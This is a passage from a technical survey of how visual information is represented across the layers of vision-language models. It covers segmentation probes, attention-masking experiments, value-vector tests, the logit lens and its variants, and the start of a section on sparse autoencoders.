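| Dog | 10 | 6 | 4 | 12 | 0.33 |

The mIoU is 0.74, although 92% of the pixels have the right label, because mIoU gives small classes the same weight as large ones. If the probe labeled the whole dog as grass and made no other mistake, accuracy would fall only to 90%, but the mIoU would fall to 0.62. Benchmarks add up the pixel counts over all test images before dividing.

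Testing correspondence doesn't require a trained probe. The researcher takes the vector at a point in one image and picks the patch in the other image whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to it. This tests whether matching parts already have similar vectors, which is a stricter condition than being decodable by a trained probe.

### The same probe at the encoder, the connector and every layer

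In *From Drop-off to Recovery*, Wu, Kim and Akata (2026) trained three VLMs that differ only in whether the image encoder is CLIP, SigLIP or DINOv2. Each uses Vicuna-7B as its language model and follows LLaVA-1.5's two training stages. CLIP and SigLIP learned from images paired with text, while DINOv2 learned from images alone.

For each model, one linear probe was trained on the encoder's output, one on the connector's output and one on each backbone layer tested. Each probe classifies every patch separately. The class scores are then arranged in the original patch grid and interpolated to the image's full resolution. The main test used ADE20K, a dataset of indoor and outdoor scenes with 150 classes. The table gives mIoU in percent, with the encoder scores calculated from the gaps that the paper reports.

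| Image encoder | Encoder output | Connector output | Best backbone layer | Best layer minus connector | Best layer minus encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 34.4 | 33.2 | 40.7 | +7.5 | +6.4 |
| DINOv2 | 45.6 | 42.9 | 44.5 | +1.6 | −1.1 |
| SigLIP | 38.7 | 31.4 | 35.4 | +4.0 | −3.3 |

All three models lose quality at the connector and regain some in the backbone, but only the CLIP model ends up scoring higher than its encoder. Scores rise sharply in the early layers and level off in the middle and late ones, except in the SigLIP model, where they peak at layer 12 of 32 and then decline. The recovery also appears on the PASCAL VOC and Cityscapes datasets, and in two VLMs with other backbones, LLaVA-OneVision and DeepSeek-VL.

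The connector processes each patch separately, so the loss must come from discarding detail or from rearranging each patch's vector in a way that makes the classes harder to separate with a linear probe. The later recovery does not show which happened, because the language model's layers can make a patch's class recoverable again by bringing in information from other patches or by reorganising what the patch's vector already contains.

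Differences in vector width complicate comparisons with the encoder. A CLIP vector has 1,024 numbers here and a backbone vector has 4,096, so the backbone probes have four times as many weights. The loss at the connector is more convincing because the score fell despite the probe's greater capacity, but the CLIP model's advantage over its encoder is somewhat less certain. The rise from the connector to the best layer is unaffected, since both have the same width.

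Wu and colleagues find it notable that layers pretrained on text can refine visual representations, but the second training stage also fine-tuned the whole backbone on visual data. A test with a frozen backbone would show how much of the improvement comes from text pretraining.

High segmentation scores also don't guarantee a better VLM. The DINOv2 model has the highest mIoU at all three stages, yet it scored 14.0 to the CLIP model's 46.9 on TextVQA, a benchmark of questions about text in images.

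### Do patches correct one another?

Attention could improve the patch representations by letting patches draw on their surroundings. To test this, Wu and colleagues chose images in which the probe confused two classes, such as a ceiling with some patches labelled "sky". They reran the model and, in every layer, stopped all image positions from attending to the "sky" patches. The "sky" patches could therefore not attend to each other or to themselves, but they could still attend to the rest of the image. In a second run, they instead blocked attention to the patches correctly labelled "ceiling". They did not retrain the probes for either run.

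With the "sky" patches blocked, the errors disappeared in earlier layers than in the normal run. With the "ceiling" patches blocked, the errors persisted, and the late layers had more of them than normal. To measure this over many images, the researchers calculated the percentage of patches mislabeled at layer 0 that still had the same wrong label at each later layer. The same pattern held when the wrong label was "sky", "ceiling" or "grass".

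The opposite effects of the two interventions are good evidence that attention between patches causes at least part of the change, because they would be hard to explain if the layers only rescaled each patch by itself. The paper concludes that correctly classified patches act as "semantic anchors" for their neighbours, which goes a little further than the evidence. Heads that average over the surrounding patches, regardless of their content, would also move a stray "sky" patch towards "ceiling". The count includes only patches that keep their original wrong label, so a ceiling patch that changes from "sky" to "wall" counts as an improvement.

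The causal mask limits this process at the start of the image, where patches can attend to few or no other patches. Wu, Kim and Akata trained a second set of models in which image positions could attend to each other in both directions. In the CLIP model, pixel accuracy at the first patch rose from 62.0% to 76.3%. The gain shrank over the following patches, and the best mIoU rose by only 0.4 points.

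The SigLIP model changed much more. Its mIoU now rose until layer 32, where it reached 41.3, 2.6 points above the encoder. So whether this backbone improves on SigLIP depends on the attention mask. Because each model trained with its own mask, the difference may come from what the model learned as well as from what each patch can attend to.

### What attention can read: value vectors

The residual stream may hold information that no attention head ever passes on. Liu, Kamath and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Representations inside the Language Model*, therefore probed a different set of vectors. At each layer, an attention head turns the vector at position $i$ into a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. The keys help determine how much attention each position receives, and the values are what the head passes on. Leaving out normalisation, the head's result at position $t$ is

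$$o_t = \sum_{i \le t} A_{ti}\, v_i, \qquad v_i = W_V h_i$$

where $A_{ti}$ is the attention weight and $W_V$ is a learned matrix. When a question position reads from the image, all it receives is a weighted sum of the image's value vectors. Probing these vectors is closer to measuring what the rest of the model can obtain, although it does not show that the model uses it.

The main experiments used LLaVA-OneVision-7B, which has 28 layers and four sets of keys and values per layer, so each patch has 112 value vectors. The researchers tested all 112 on six tasks and reported the best score for each. They describe all but the first task as zero-shot, meaning without task-specific training. For the first, they trained a linear classifier on five examples.

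| Task and dataset | Method | Original SigLIP | Fine-tuned encoder, after connector | Best value vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreground segmentation, Pascal-5i | Linear classifier from five examples | 27.3 | 24.2 | 26.2 |
| Co-segmentation, MSRC | Cluster patches across images of similar objects | 62.0 | 58.4 | 61.6 |
| Semantic segmentation, ImageNet-S | Match patches to the class name | 59.1 | 51.1 | 54.6 |
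| Referring expressions, RefCOCO | Match patches to a phrase describing one object | 61.7 | 59.6 | 64.8 |
| Semantic correspondence, SPair-71K | Nearest patch in the other image | 41.6 | 36.9 | 46.1 |
| Temporal correspondence, DAVIS | Nearest patch in other video frames | 59.8 | 57.4 | 65.8 |

The best value vector beats the backbone's input on all six tasks. But the original SigLIP encoder also beats that input on all six, and it beats the best value vector on the first three. LLaVA-OneVision's training fine-tuned the encoder along with the rest of the model. Liu and colleagues measured the fine-tuned version only after the connector, so their comparison can't separate the effect of the fine-tuning from that of the connector.

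Choosing the best of 112 vectors favours the backbone, since a few will score well by chance. This matters for a two-point difference, as on Pascal-5i, but is unlikely to explain the nine-point gain on SPair-71K.

Average quality across the segmentation tasks rises until layers 14 and 15, about halfway through the language model, and then drops steeply. Correspondence quality stays near the input's level at first, rises sharply in layers 7 to 10, falls sharply until layer 13 and then declines steadily. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Llama-3-LLaVA-NeXT-8B, segmentation quality also rises over roughly the first two thirds of the layers and falls later.

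Scores on the segmentation tasks follow two patterns that the average obscures. Scores on ImageNet-S and RefCOCO, which match patches to text, climb steadily until layer 17 or 18. Scores on the two tasks that use no text start high, decline over about the first ten layers, recover by about layer 17 and fall again. Part of the steady climb on ImageNet-S and RefCOCO may therefore be increasing alignment with text, since a patch's score on those tasks depends on its similarity to the vector for a word or phrase.

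The backbone may retain visual information despite the late drop. The matrix $W_V$ selects only part of the residual stream, and in late layers that part may contain something other than object boundaries. This could explain why Wu and colleagues, who probed the whole residual stream, found a plateau in their CLIP model instead of a drop.

Text that precedes the image can also affect LLaVA-OneVision's value vectors. When the researchers put a sentence describing a highway at night before images from a driving dataset, the segmentation score rose from 63.4 to 68.2. A sentence describing a city street by day lowered the score to 62.1. On RefCOCO and SPair-71K, a fitting prefix improved the score by half a point or less.

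### Weakening the encoder on purpose

Takishita, Gala and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, tested what the backbone can do with a poor encoder, which comparisons of good encoders don't show. They damaged the encoder and measured how much the backbone restored. The task was to identify parts of animals and people, such as a cat's ear, that are hard to recognise from a patch alone. The data contained 2,840 annotated regions in 567 images.

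They measured success with the logit lens, so their results concern whether a part is readable in the vocabulary. For every patch in the region, they found the rank of the part's name among all $|V|$ vocabulary entries at each layer. The score is

$$r = 1 - \frac{\log(\text{rank})}{\log |V|}$$

In a ranking of 32,000 entries, a name in first place scores 1, one in tenth place scores 0.78 and one in hundredth place scores 0.56. Each region gets the score of its highest-scoring patch. Average scores for the intact LLaVA-1.5-13B ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, depending on the kind of animal.

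The researchers then blocked attention between the region and the rest of the image:

- Blocking it in the backbone alone lowered the scores only slightly, so the patches entered the backbone with most of the context they needed.
- Blocking it in both the encoder and the backbone caused a large drop, with little recovery in later layers.
- Blocking it in the encoder alone left the final scores much closer to those of the intact model than to those of the model with both blocked.

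The last result shows that the backbone can supply context that the encoder did not, but not that it can do all of the encoder's work. The patches outside the region could still attend to each other in the encoder, so the patches of the cat's body may have already encoded "cat" when they reached the backbone. The backbone would then only need to move this information to the isolated ear patch and combine it with what that patch already encoded.

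How much the backbone restores depends on its size and on which encoder layers are blocked. When the researchers blocked only the last six of CLIP's 24 layers, LLaVA-1.5-13B recovered completely, but the 7B models did not. Blocking the last 12 layers did more lasting damage, and blocking the last 18 was almost as harmful as blocking all 24. The context that the backbone cannot restore therefore seems to come mostly from layers 7 to 18, since blocking the first six as well does little further damage. Takishita and colleagues instead conclude that the first six layers extract low-level features that the backbone cannot replace.

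In the intact 13B model, the scores jump at relative depths of about 0.2 and 0.4. Blocking more of the encoder moved these jumps to later layers. The depth at which a concept becomes readable therefore depends on what the encoder has already done, even when the backbone's weights are the same. A layer number measured with one encoder may not hold for another.

### Depth probes before 2025

An earlier study, *Elevating Visual Perception in Multimodal LLMs with Visual Embedding Distillation* (Jain, Yang and colleagues, December 2024), also found a peak in the middle of the backbone. It probed a LLaVA-1.5-style model with a Llama-3-8B backbone. The probes predicted the features that specialised vision networks produce for the same image, rather than labels. These networks included one for depth and one for segmentation. The score is the cosine similarity between the predicted and actual features.

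The depth and segmentation probes did best in layers 12 to 24 of 32 (0.38 to 0.75 of the way through the model) and worse in later layers. These probes are more powerful than linear ones because each has an attention layer that gathers information from all positions in the sequence, including the text. Moving information between patches therefore shouldn't improve the score much, so the improvement by the middle layers suggests that the early layers change the form of the information as well as its location.

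The same study found that, after the first training stage, depth similarity fell from 0.545 at the encoder to 0.531 at the connector, and segmentation similarity fell from 0.512 to 0.495. Similarity to features from a CLIP-based image generator, which are already aligned with text, rose from 0.719 to 0.781. Apparently, some spatial detail was lost at the connector as the features became more aligned with text.

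Jain and colleagues avoided this loss by training another connector with an added objective, for the backbone's layers to predict the specialised features. The connector's output scored 0.554 for depth, slightly above the encoder. After the second training stage, the model's accuracy on the depth questions in CV-Bench, a visual perception benchmark, was 71.5%, compared with 62.8% for the standard model.

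They also report a correlation of 0.98 between depth-probe scores and CV-Bench accuracy over six models. Five of the six share an encoder and a backbone and differ only in training, so the correlation is weak evidence about VLMs in general. The sixth, EVE-7B, has no image encoder. Its probe scores start lower than the LLaVA model's and keep rising into the deep layers, as one would expect if its backbone also has to do the visual processing that an encoder would otherwise do.

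### Information that survives but goes unused

Better visual representations help only if the model uses them when it answers. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025) gave encoders and VLMs the same six tasks, including depth, correspondence and matching art styles. They paired four encoders with Vicuna and trained only the connector. They tested the encoders directly, mostly by comparing the similarity of their vectors, though for depth they trained a separate prediction network. They tested the VLMs with multiple-choice questions.

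The encoders did far better than the VLMs built on them. On the depth task, DINOv2 scored 88.7% and its VLM scored 65.3%, compared with 59.7% when the VLM received a blank image. On a task that involves picking which of four marked points shows the same spot under different lighting or from a different angle, DINOv2 scored 81.9% and its VLM scored 17.0%, below the 25% expected from guessing. DINOv2 was the best encoder on five of the six tasks, but its VLM was not the best VLM on any of them.

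To find out where the information was lost, Fu and colleagues repeated the encoder tests on the connector and on the backbone's layers. Scores did not decline significantly until the last layer, where they dropped sharply on some tasks. This drop doesn't affect the model's answer, because no later layer reads from the image positions. The information was therefore still present in every layer that the answer could draw on.

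The two tests are not equally hard, however. For correspondence, the locations of the marked points were given in the encoder test, whereas the VLM had to find the dots, read their letters and relate them to the question. Tuning the prompt on 1,000 examples helped only a little. Fine-tuning the language model on 5,000 examples generally helped more than fine-tuning the connector or the encoder with the same number of trainable weights. It also increased attention to the marked points and their letters, most visibly in layers 4 to 6. This supports the view that the language model's use of the image is what limits performance, but the model may have partly learned the format of the task.

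*Visual Representations inside the Language Model* found a similar gap example by example. LLaVA-OneVision answered 53.8% of 234 two-option questions about art style correctly, while choosing the option with the more similar value vectors would have been right 81.1% of the time. The gap was much smaller for semantic correspondence, 36% against 41%.

In other models, the backbone does appear to lose information. *Response Wide Shut?* (2025) trained probes to identify the objects in PASCAL VOC photographs and compared them with the models' text answers. For BLIP-2, scores were 98.0 at the encoder, 99.0 at the connector, 57.6 at the language model's output and 38.0 for the answers. For InstructBLIP, a version of BLIP-2 trained on instructions, they were 98.0, 98.6, 95.0 and 70.0. Most of BLIP-2's drop therefore occurs between the connector and the language model's output, while most of InstructBLIP's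 occurs between that output and the answers.

VLMs may leave some visual information unused because they depend on being able to name what they compare. *VLMs Need Words* (2026) reports that VLMs match objects across images much better when the objects have names, even though probes find enough information to match them in both cases. Teaching a model arbitrary names for new shapes removed much of the gap. If this explanation is right, visual detail that the model doesn't associate with a word can pass through every layer and still have little effect on the answer.

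### Refinement, recovery and loss

The clearest refinement beyond the encoder is in the CLIP model of Wu, Kim and Akata, where patches became easier to classify than at any earlier stage. The correspondence and referring-expression scores in LLaVA-OneVision also show refinement, because the best value vectors beat both the original and the fine-tuned SigLIP. None of these results exceeds the information-theoretic limit set by the encoder.

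With DINOv2, and with SigLIP under the causal mask, the backbone regained some of the quality lost at the connector but did not reach the encoder's level. The same happened with LLaVA-OneVision on its other three segmentation tasks, though there the loss may have begun when training altered the encoder.

Performance drops at the connector and in the later layers. Three of the studies found a decline between the original encoder and the backbone's input, but Fu and colleagues found no significant decline with their similarity tests, so the size of this drop depends on the task and the measure. In the later layers, performance declines from around the middle of the backbone for the value vectors and the depth probes, but stays mostly level for the linear segmentation probes.

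The backbone probably refines segmentation more when the encoder's own segmentation is weaker. Of the three encoders that Wu and colleagues tested, CLIP had the lowest segmentation score and gained the most, while DINOv2 had the highest and gained the least. This can be reconciled with the finding by Takishita and colleagues that attention in the backbone adds little when CLIP is intact, because their score needs only one good patch per region, while mIoU depends on every patch. A backbone that spreads the right label from a few good patches to the rest would raise mIoU considerably but hardly change their score.

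## Reading image positions through the output vocabulary

Unlike the segmentation probes, the logit lens needs no labelled data. In LLaVA-1.5, the number of correct object words it finds peaks about four fifths of the way through the backbone, which suggests that visual concepts emerge late. Later studies mostly confirm this peak but do not support the further conclusion that the concepts are missing from earlier layers.

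### From a patch vector to a word

The logit lens, which the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced for text models in 2020, turns the vector at position $i$ and layer $l$ into a probability for every vocabulary entry:

$$p_i^l = \mathrm{softmax}\left(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_i^l)\right)$$

Here $W_U$ is the output matrix, with one row per vocabulary entry, and norm is the normalisation that the model performs just before it. In LLaMA and Qwen backbones this is, apart from a tiny constant,

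$$\mathrm{norm}(h) = g \odot \frac{h}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d} h_j^2}}$$

where $d$ is the width of the vector and $g$ is a list of learned weights, one for each number in it. Dividing by the vector's size changes the probabilities but not the order of the words. The weights can change the order, so a lens that leaves them out may return a different word.

The toy backbone from the first section shows the difference. It scores "the" by the first number and "dog" by the second. Suppose the learned weights are 1, 2 and 1.

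| Layer | Dog patch | Top word without normalisation | Normalised vector | Scores (the, dog, cat) | Top word | Probability of "dog" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | (3, 0, 1) | the | (1.64, 0, 0.55) | 1.64, 0, 0 | the | 0.14 |
| 16 | (3, 2, 1) | the | (1.39, 1.85, 0.46) | 1.39, 1.85, −1.85 | dog | 0.60 |
| 24 | (3, 4, 1) | dog | (1.02, 2.72, 0.34) | 1.02, 2.72, −2.72 | dog | 0.84 |

With normalisation, "dog" is the top word by layer 16. Without it, "the" still leads there.

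The layer at which a real image patch first decodes into informative words depends on the object, even within one model. In *Encoded but Unused*, Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) decoded five random patches from each of three objects at every layer of LLaVA-1.6-7B, a version of LLaVA-NeXT with a Mistral backbone. The patches on a plate gave nothing informative until the middle layers, where they gave "plate", "white" and "round". The patches on a hat and a bowl gave "hat" and "bowl" in the earliest layers, and "red" and "glass" later.

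### The best layer in LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2-VL

Neo and colleagues were among the first to apply the lens systematically to image positions. They took 170 COCO photographs, each with an object covering roughly half the picture's width and a third of its height. At every layer of LLaVA-1.5, they counted the object's patches whose top word was the name of its class. For each image, they then picked the layer with the highest count. This layer was on average 25.7 of 33, and an average of 23.7% of the object's patches had the correct top word there.

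The best layer is the one where correct words are most common, which can be well after they first appear. Suppose the share of a dog's patches that decode to "dog" is 0% at layer 8, 5% at layer 12, 15% at layer 18, 24% at layer 26 and 20% at layer 32. The best layer is 26, but the word appears by layer 12 and passes half its peak share by layer 18. An average of best layers also doesn't show how much they differ between images. Because the 23.7% figure averages each image's maximum, the average share at any single layer can't be higher than that and is probably lower.

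However, the count misses many fitting words. Patches on a patterned sweater decoded to "diam" (the start of "diamond") and "cross", and patches on a child's face to "gaz" (the start of "gaze"). None of these is a COCO class name, so they would count as failures. The 23.7% is therefore a minimum for the share of patches that are readable at the best layer.

In Qwen2-VL-2B, the same analysis of 253 photographs gave 6.5% correct words at the best layer, which was on average layer 25.1 of 29. Its relative depth was 0.86 to 0.90, depending on how the layers are numbered, compared with 0.77 to 0.80 for LLaVA-1.5. Unlike LLaVA-1.5, Qwen2-VL-2B also produced some correct words in its early layers. Neo and colleagues suggest that its cross-attention connector provides a better initial mapping. However, the earlier Qwen-VL had that kind of connector, whereas Qwen2-VL uses a small network that merges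 neighbouring patches, so the early matches remain unexplained.

Neo and colleagues were surprised that the logit lens works on images at all, because LLaVA is never trained to predict a word at an image position. One possible explanation is the proposal in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues, 2024) that a language model's intermediate layers place inputs with the same meaning near one another, whether the input is English, another language, an image or a sound. Wu and colleagues also found logit lens patterns for images and audio comparable to those in LLaVA.

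The lens offers only indirect support for this hypothesis, because a patch that is readable in the vocabulary need not be aligned with text.

Some readings may also originate in the language model rather than the image. In a picture of several apples, background patches decoded to numbers that could be a count of the apples. Replacing those visual tokens with an average token did not change the model's description, and the numbers still appeared in the lens. Neo and colleagues suspect that the language model produced them. By contrast, removing the object's own patches often stopped the model from naming the object.

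### Word maps of whole images

Neo and colleagues looked only at the patches of one object. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reading Images Like Texts*, decoded every patch and arranged the top words by patch position to form what they call a token map. In the map for a photograph of a bear on a log, "bear" fills most of the bear's outline, with "ears" and "face" in places and "rock", "logs" and "water" around it. Punctuation marks and the word "in" are scattered throughout.

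To choose a layer for these maps, they calculated each layer's emergence rate, $n^*/N_V$, where $n^*$ is the number of an image's $N_V$ patches that decode to the name of any object annotated in that image. Over 500 images from GQA, a collection of annotated photographs, object names emerged most clearly at layer 25 of 32 in LLaVA-1.5-7B. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B they chose the final layer. The LLaVA result agrees with that of Neo and colleagues, although this measure counts a match with any object in the picture and includes background patches.

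Li and colleagues also describe a move from guessing to exact categories that begins around layer 11 of the image encoder. They cut the encoder short after each of its layers in turn, passed the result through the rest of the model, and read the token map at layer 25 of the backbone. They used the map to answer questions from POPE, a benchmark that asks whether a given object is in the picture. They counted the answer as "yes" if the object's name or a synonym appeared anywhere in the map.

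With up to about 11 encoder layers, accuracy was no better than guessing. It then rose steadily, and with the full encoder it was almost identical to the accuracy of the model's normal answers. In a separate test on 50 images, words for attributes such as colour and texture became more common from encoder layer 5, peaked at around layer 15 and then gave way to object names. Li and colleagues conclude that the encoder recognises attributes before categories.

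The connector complicates this conclusion because it was trained to convert the output of the full encoder. Poor maps from a shortened encoder could mean that the early layers have not identified the object, or that the connector cannot convert their output. Li and colleagues argue that the residual stream carries early outputs forward, so the connector was exposed to them in training, but they acknowledge that training a new connector for each layer would be more rigorous. If they are right, much of object identification happens before the backbone, and the peak at layer 25 mainly reflects when the result takes the form of a word.

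Video models show a similar pattern in the backbone. In *CircuitProbe*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) applied the lens to patches of target objects in video frames, using models from the LLaVA-NeXT, LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen2.5-VL families. The share of patches whose top word was correct stayed low in the early layers, rose sharply in the middle-to-late layers and then levelled off. The average probability of the correct word followed the same curve. In a clip of a person standing up, words related to sitting still appeared at one position in frames where the person had already begun to rise.

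### When the right word is not the top word

The lens ranks the entire vocabulary, so counting only the top word discards most of its output. Cho and Kim (2025), in *Revisit What You See*, measured how much this matters by decoding 173,173 visual tokens from 500 COCO photographs at the final layer of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, whose vocabulary has 151,665 entries. They counted a visual token as correct if its highest-ranked words included a name for any object in the image, even one far from the token's patch. They then repeated the count with the vocabulary restricted to 176 object words covering 62 categories.

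| Words considered | Correct name ranked first | Correct name in the top 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Full vocabulary | 2.03% | 21.72% |
| 176 object words | 40.44% | 89.24% |

Cho and Kim conclude that visual tokens hold rich information about objects, but that words of other kinds obscure it. Of the two figures for the restricted vocabulary, 40.44% is much stronger evidence for this than 89.24%. An image that shows three of the 62 categories has about eight correct words among the 176. Thirty words drawn at random would include at least one of the eight 78% of the time, so 89.24% is only modestly better than chance. A single random word would be correct about 5% of the time, far below 40.44%. Part of the 40.44% could still come from a general preference for common answers such as "person", which a test with mismatched images would reveal.

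The 2.03% is not directly comparable with the 6.5% for Qwen2-VL-2B. Cho and Kim included background patches and used the final layer for every image, while Neo and colleagues counted only an object's patches at each image's best layer. The models also differ.

Veikherman and colleagues built a measure, called VELens, that uses only the order of the words. For a patch $k_i$ at layer $l$, it takes the best rank $r_l(k_i)$ that any spelling of the target word achieves, and calculates the share of a set of competing words $T^-$ that rank below it:

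$$s_l(k_i) = \frac{1}{|T^-|}\sum_{u \in T^-}\mathbb{1}\left\{\mathrm{rank}_l(k_i,u) > r_l(k_i)\right\}$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 if the condition in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. For a yellow car, the word "yellow" competes with ten other colours in four spellings each, which makes 40 entries. If "yellow" ranks 5,000th in the vocabulary and 36 of those 40 entries rank lower, the patch scores 0.9. The patch's top word could still be "in", which would be a failure if only top words were counted.

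The word "car" is scored against every other entry in the vocabulary. The measure then compares the patches inside the car's bounding box with those outside it. A small classifier receives one score per layer (32 for LLaVA-1.6-7B, 28 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B) and learns to tell the two regions apart. A second classifier receives attribute scores only from inside the box and learns to predict whether the attribute is present.

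The dataset has 6,074 photographs labelled with colours, materials and shapes. The table gives each method's AUC, the probability that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

| Property | LLaVA-1.6: word ranks | LLaVA-1.6: word probability | Qwen2.5-VL: word ranks | Qwen2.5-VL: word probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.78 |
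| Material | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.94 | 0.82 |
| Shape | 0.91 | 0.64 | 0.87 | 0.67 |
| Object | 0.90 | 0.53 | 0.81 | 0.58 |

The probability method uses the highest probability that the target word reaches at any patch in the box and any layer. For objects, it performs close to chance, while the ranks distinguish inside the box from outside well. The rank method also benefits from a trained classifier that uses every layer, so the difference may not come only from using ranks instead of probabilities. Still, most of the information about an object seems to lie in the ranking below the words that the lens would normally display.

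Veikherman and colleagues trained a separate classifier on each layer's score and found no universal layer at which the evidence appears, though it generally strengthened with depth. In Qwen2.5-VL, evidence for material was already strong in the early layers, while evidence for colour and object rose sharply near the end. In LLaVA-1.6, object evidence grew more gradually.

### Errors despite encoded evidence

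Veikherman and colleagues used these classifiers to study why VLMs give wrong answers to questions such as "What is the color of the traffic light?" The image positions may lack the necessary evidence, or they may hold it but the model fails to use it. The researchers counted an error as a failure to use the evidence if the classifiers detected both the object and its correct attribute. To detect the object, the final version replaced word ranks with a classifier that measures how strongly the object's name in the question attends to the patches inside the box. This raised the combined AUC to 0.95 for LLaVA-1.6 and 0.91 for Qwen2.5-VL.

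By this estimate, 84.4% of LLaVA-1.6's errors and 70.0% of Qwen2.5-VL's occurred although the evidence was encoded. Because the classifiers can be wrong, the researchers also calculated a lower bound by adding noise to the object, enough to weaken the evidence without changing the right answer:

$$\text{share of errors with encoded evidence} \ge 1 - \frac{P(\text{not detected in the original image})}{P(\text{not detected in the noisy image})}$$

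Both probabilities refer to questions the model got wrong. For LLaVA-1.6, the classifiers detected no evidence in 15.6% of errors. The reported bound of 77.5% implies that noise raised this share to about 69%. The bound for Qwen2.5-VL is 61.0%.

The bound assumes that when the evidence really is missing, the classifiers fail to detect it at least as often as they do in the noisy images. Nobody can check this assumption directly, and cues from the object's identity could make it false. For example, if the image positions encode "banana" but have lost the colour, "yellow" might still outrank the other colours because the two words are associated in text.

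The classifiers also have an easier task than the model, because they are given the object's patches and the attribute to check, and they can use every layer. In earlier experiments on LLaVA-NeXT, erasing the image positions after layer 12 hardly affected the coherence of the model's descriptions. If the same is true here, evidence that appears only in late layers may come too late to influence the answer. Some of the errors would then be cases of late encoding, even though the evidence counts as encoded under the classifier test.

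Increasing attention from the question to the object's patches corrected 25.2% of the errors with detected evidence and 12% of the others, which gives some support for distinguishing the two groups. Most errors in both groups remained, so poor attention to the right region cannot be the only problem.

### Next words and function words

In the last layers, the lens has a different weakness. A language model trained on text uses each position to predict the next word, so a late vector may reflect what should follow more than what is there. Krojer and colleagues found an example in an image containing written text. At a patch showing the word "couch", the lens returned "potato". The backbone had evidently recognized the word, but a count of matching words would score the patch as a failure.

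This tendency could also explain the many function words in token maps, since "in" or a comma is a likely continuation after almost any noun. *When Language Overwrites Vision* (2026) points to a related cause. It decoded patches at layers 26 to 28 and mostly got commas, articles and prepositions. Removing a component that the vectors shared with text in general produced words such as "bench", "refrigerator" and "deck". The patches therefore still held information about the objects, but the shared component had outweighed it in the scores.

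Next-word prediction might explain why LLaVA-1.5's count peaks around layer 25 rather than at the final layer. This pattern doesn't hold for every model, since Li and colleagues found the final layer most suitable for Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

### Silence in the early layers

Krojer and colleagues tested the lens on nine models, which paired three image encoders with three frozen language models. GPT-5 judged whether any of a patch's top five words fitted the image. In every model, less than 25% of patches passed in the lower layers. At layers 24 and 30, 60–80% passed in the models built on the language model OLMo. In three of the other models, the share stayed low even in the later layers. When the researchers compared the visual tokens with vectors from real sentences, most tokens had fitting matches at every layer, so the lens failed to detect information that was present in the tokens.

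The usual explanation is that early vectors are not yet in the output matrix's format. *Agentic Large Language Models* gives the example of positional information at layer 2 that lies in directions the output matrix ignores. Belrose and colleagues proposed a remedy for text models in 2023, the tuned lens, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) credits with revealing facts at earlier layers than the plain lens does. It adds a trained correction at each layer, consisting of a matrix $A_l$ and a vector $b_l$:

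$$q_i^l = \mathrm{softmax}\left(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(A_l h_i^l + b_l)\right)$$

Training makes $q_i^l$ resemble the model's final prediction $p_i^L$ at the same position by minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_i^L \,\|\, q_i^l) = \sum_{w} p_i^L(w)\log\frac{p_i^L(w)}{q_i^l(w)}$$

The sum runs over all the words $w$ in the vocabulary. As *LLM Microscope* (2025) describes it, the training data are ordinary pretraining text.

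Krojer and colleagues found that the tuned lens made visual tokens no more interpretable than the plain lens did. The training objective may explain this. A correction trained on text may not suit image vectors. One trained on image positions would be trained to reproduce the model's final prediction there, which is often "in" or a comma, so a perfectly tuned lens would return the same token even at layer 2. The tuned lens's failure is therefore little evidence that early visual tokens lack content.

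Stronger evidence comes from a correction the model already contains. In *Using OCR Heads to Verbalize Image Semantics*, Feucht, Krojer and colleagues (2026) placed random English words on photographs and asked VLMs to transcribe them. They scored every attention head by how strongly its output favoured the written word, and kept the top 10%. Most of these heads were in late layers, and disabling them left the models unable to read. The heads also handled more than text. When the researchers forced them to attend to a bird's wing in Qwen3-VL-8B, the model answered "feathers".

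What such a head passes on from a position is a fixed linear function of the vector there. Feucht and colleagues added up these functions for the selected set $S$ and applied the logit lens to the result:

$$M = \sum_{(l,h) \in S} W_O^{(l,h)} W_V^{(l,h)}, \qquad p_i^l = \mathrm{softmax}\left(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(M h_i^l)\right)$$

Here $W_V^{(l,h)}$ extracts the value vector for head $h$ of layer $l$, and $W_O^{(l,h)}$ converts it back to the width of the residual stream. The matrix $M$ contains only the model's weights. The researchers used labelled data to select the heads, but the labels were written words, so $M$ could not have learned to recognise clouds or birds from them.

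With this matrix, patches mapped to fitting words from layer 0, such as "cloud" for a patch of cloud. To measure the effect, the researchers tested whether the highest probability of an object's name at any patch predicted whether the object was in the image. The new lens separated images with and without the object almost perfectly at every layer, while the plain lens worked reliably only in late layers. Using all the attention heads instead of the selected ones gave a weaker effect.

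These results change what the late peak means. The plain lens tests whether the vector at an image position already points towards a word in the output matrix. The vector could supply the correct answer without doing so at any layer, because the heads that read it can convert its content into a word as they move it to where the answer forms.

The new lens locates objects less well than it detects them. It scored an mIoU of 0.190 in Qwen3-VL-8B when each word's highest probability across layers was used to outline objects in COCO photographs. The plain lens scored 0.161, and randomly chosen heads scored 0.167. Feucht and colleagues suggest that some patches store general information about the picture, such as one that decoded to "outdoors". So a fitting word at an early layer is good evidence that the image positions as a group encode an object, but weaker evidence that the object's own patch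 does.

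## Sparse autoencoders trained on text

The logit lens compares the vectors at every layer with one fixed set of directions, the rows of the output matrix. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) provides a separate set of directions for each layer, learned from the language model's vectors at that layer when it processes text. Venhoff and colleagues used such SAEs and found that image vectors match the backbone's language features only from about layer 18 of 26. This is good evidence that image vectors become more like text vectors from the same layer as they pass through the backbone, but much weaker evidence that the concepts are missing from the early layers.

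### How a dictionary rebuilds a vector

An SAE is a network with one wide hidden layer. It encodes a vector $x$ as a long list of feature activations $f(x)$, most of them zero, and decodes that list into an approximation $\hat{x}$:

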